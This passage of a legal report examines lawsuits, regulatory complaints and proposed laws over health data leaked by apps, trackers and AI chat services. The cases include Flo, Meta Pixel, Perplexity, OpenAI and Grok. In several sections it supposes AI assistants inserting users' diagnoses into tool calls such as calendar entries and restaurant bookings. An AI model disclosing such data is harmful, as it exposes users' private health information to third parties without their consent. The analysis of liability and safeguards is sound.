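Flo's users also sued the companies that had received their data. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had violated the 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act by intentionally eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved.

The jury reached that finding even though the FTC's case over the same data had been against Flo alone and Meta's terms banned developers from sending it health data. After the verdict, Meta pointed to those terms, said it strongly disagreed, and said it was exploring its legal options. The jury did not decide how much Meta should pay. The law allows $5,000 per violation, so the total across many users could be very large.

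Google and Flo settled before the verdict. Google agreed to pay $48 million, and Flo, which had paid nothing under its FTC settlement, agreed to pay $8 million.

A larger case may follow from a November 2026 ruling in which a federal judge let Facebook users sue as four classes over health data that Meta allegedly collected from healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. To certify a class, a judge usually has to find that the questions its members share matter more than their individual differences. That is easier to show if the same tracker ran the same code for everyone.

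Other cases about Meta's tracker, the Meta Pixel, have had mixed results in California's federal courts:

- A claim against the pharmacy company Express Scripts survived a motion to dismiss. As Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports, the user had sufficiently alleged that Meta intercepted health information while it was in transit.
- A claim about food-bank websites failed. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) explains that the court saw no concrete injury and found that the users had consented.
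- A claim about California's motor-vehicle department failed because the drivers had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

### Lawsuits over AI assistants

On March 31, 2026, Perplexity user David Noel sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in San Francisco. He alleged that trackers had sent Meta and Google full and partial transcripts of conversations, even in Perplexity's Incognito mode. According to *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* (Batt, 2026), Noel had asked for legal and financial advice. His claims included wiretapping, consumer-protection violations and deceit.

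Perplexity told the Redwood City Pulse that it had not been served with a matching lawsuit and so could not verify the claims.

Noel withdrew the case on May 1, before any defendant had answered the allegations. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that Noel can refile, and quotes an observer who thought the withdrawal was tactical. The published tests support a narrower claim than the complaint makes. According to LeakyLM, Perplexity sent Meta the web addresses of conversations and an identifying cookie until it removed Meta's tracker on April 3. The researchers did not report seeing Perplexity send transcripts, although Meta could have used an address to open a guest's whole conversation.

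OpenAI faces a similar case. On May 13, Amargo Couture accused it of sending conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* (2026). The allegation closely matches the traffic that Bekos and colleagues recorded from ChatGPT that month.

OpenAI's main defence is consent. In August it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had accepted terms and a privacy policy that allow it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to the filing quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Couture had already amended the complaint to quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally". Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that its policy covers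 prompts on every subject, including health.

If a court accepts that defence, vague wording in a policy could protect a provider from most claims of this kind. Batt argues that California's wiretapping law may require more than a click on "I agree" to a generic policy. She also points out that a company could defeat all the claims in the Perplexity case by clearly asking for informed consent first.

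Courts don't always accept that users agreed to a provider's terms. xAI tried to move a Grok user's privacy case to Texas, as its terms required, but the judge refused because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not draw enough attention to those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling concerned only where the case would be heard, but a user could raise the same objection if a provider argued in its defence that the user had consented.

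### Complaints under European law

Two sets of European rules apply. The GDPR covers almost any use of personal data and generally forbids companies from using health data without explicit consent or another specific justification. The ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent before storing or reading information on a user's device, for example in a cookie, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

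The ePrivacy argument is strongest against trackers that keep running after the user rejects cookies. Providers can respond by classifying a tool as necessary, as Anthropic did with Intercom's support widget. LeakyLM argues that the widget may still break the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, because it sends details such as the user's subscription plan to Intercom even if the user never opens the widget.

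The EU's highest court has interpreted "health data" broadly. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the customer might be buying them for someone else. By the same reasoning, a chat title such as "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" would probably be health data too, even if the user might have been asking about her father.

The IMDEA team sent its findings to data protection authorities, and Rijo reported in October 2026 that Spain's authority had asked for an EU-level review. That request doesn't mean that any provider has broken the law. Spain probably could not have dealt with all the providers alone, because under the GDPR the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, that country is Ireland.

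Individuals can also sue. PPC Land notes that a German court awarded one person €5,000 in July 2025 over Meta's tracking tools.

For an assistant's tool calls, the GDPR matters more than the ePrivacy Directive. The provider's servers send the data, so the call may not involve storing or reading anything on the user's phone.

### A US bill that covers prompts

The Health and Location Data Protection Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress, would ban data brokers from selling or sharing health data and ban anyone else from providing it to them. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on July 13, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither version has become law.

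The U.S. House of Representatives' *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026) expressly defines health data to include prompts that people enter into an AI system to ask about health. The definition also covers facts that a company infers, so a broker could not avoid the ban by selling a list of people who had probably become pregnant. The FTC, the states and affected individuals could sue, and the penalty could reach 15% of the parent company's annual revenue.

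The bill would still not cover many of the leaks described so far. It defines a data broker as a company that sells or otherwise provides data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. It excludes companies to the extent that their product is something other than personal data. Meta might therefore argue that receiving a chat title does not make it a broker, because it sells advertisements.

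The bill also excludes companies to the extent that they transmit data at the user's request. A calendar company that received an unnecessary diagnosis and kept it would probably not be a broker either. But if a booking service sold the diagnosis to an advertiser, the ban could apply, because the service had received it from the assistant and not from the user.

### Proving a leak in court

The Flo precedent applies fairly directly to trackers on chat pages. An expert can reload the page, repeat the steps and show the judge a conversation title going to Meta. If the provider has since removed the tracker, the expert needs a dated recording and the old code, but can still explain how the tracker worked. Because the code was the same for many users, evidence from one account can help prove what happened on others.

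Intent is harder to prove. Bekos and colleagues found that many leaks were side effects of trackers routinely collecting page titles. This could help a provider against a claim that requires intent, but not necessarily against the FTC, which need only show that the provider misled users or treated them unfairly.

Wiretapping law is a poor fit for an AI assistant's tool calls. Meta allegedly listened in on communications between users and Flo. But if an assistant writes a new message containing "gestational diabetes" and sends it to a calendar company, the company has not intercepted anything. The user would need another claim, such as negligence or a broken promise to share only relevant information.

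A user who sued would also have to show that the leak happened to her. Suppose tests find that an assistant includes a user's diagnosis in 5% of restaurant bookings, and 1,000 people with that diagnosis have each made one booking. About 50 of them probably had their diagnosis sent to a restaurant. But a US civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the chance for each person is only 5%, so all 1,000 could lose if the tests were the only evidence.

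The provider's log would solve this problem because it records the messages the model actually sent, which would identify the 50 people. But users need some evidence before a court will order the provider to produce the log. A judge dismissed a complaint over Gemini's access to emails, chats and video calls because the users could not specify what data Google had accessed, though they may try again (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*).

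If the provider has deleted its logs to keep intruders from reading them, this proof is gone, unless the provider first gave each user a copy of her tool calls.

### Dividing responsibility among several companies

Several parties may have contributed to the diagnosis ending up in the calendar, and each can plausibly blame the others. One company trained the model, and another may have built the assistant and decided which records to load. The calendar company offered a free-text field, and the user may have approved the entry without reading it.

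Courts have dealt with simpler versions of this. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that a shop with a Facebook button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did next. Under the GDPR, someone harmed by unlawful use of their data can claim full compensation from any company responsible for that use, and that company can then recover part of it from the others. The user doesn't have to work out each company's share.

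In the United States, the FTC acted against Flo and a jury held Meta liable over much of the same data, so both the sender and the recipient can be responsible for one transmission. A company that receives data because of a model's mistake has a better excuse than Meta had. If a model mistakenly puts a diagnosis in a calendar entry, the calendar company can hardly refuse it, because it can't distinguish the diagnosis from text the user wanted to write. The company would be more clearly at fault if it kept or sold the diagnosis after learning of the mistake.

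### Strict duties or required safeguards

Lawmakers could hold providers responsible for every leak, however careful they had been. The main argument is that providers can measure and reduce leaks, while users can do neither. In the earlier example, an assistant makes 10 million calls a day and leaks data in one of every 100,000. If each of the 100 daily leaks cost the provider $5,000, the total would be about $183 million a year. Reducing the leak rate to one in a million would save about $164 million a year, which would pay for a lot of engineering. The provider could choose how to reduce leaks, and users wouldn't have to prove that the provider had been careless.

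This incentive depends on leaks being discovered. If only one in 100 were, the annual cost would fall to $1.8 million, and a provider that monitored its assistant closely would mainly be collecting evidence against itself. Strict liability could also push providers to remove useful features, and it requires a clear definition of a leak, which is difficult where reasonable users disagree, as with the restaurant and the raw fish.

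The alternative is to require particular safeguards, such as masking chat pages, limiting the fields in plug-ins and testing each new model before release. A regulator can check most of these before anyone suffers harm, and a careful company knows in advance what it has to do. The GDPR already requires security measures appropriate to the risk. But a company can meet every listed requirement and still leak data, particularly if the rules were written for older assistants.

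Strict duties make most sense for trackers on chat pages, because a provider can find these leaks with a simple test and stop them completely by changing its website. For text that a model writes, no provider can promise zero leaks without giving up much of what the assistant does. It is probably fairer there to require providers to use safeguards, measure the leak rate and notify affected users. The Health Breach Notification Rule may already require the notices, but its deadline starts only when the company discovers a breach or reasonably should have discovered it, so a regulator would also have to make providers look for leaks.
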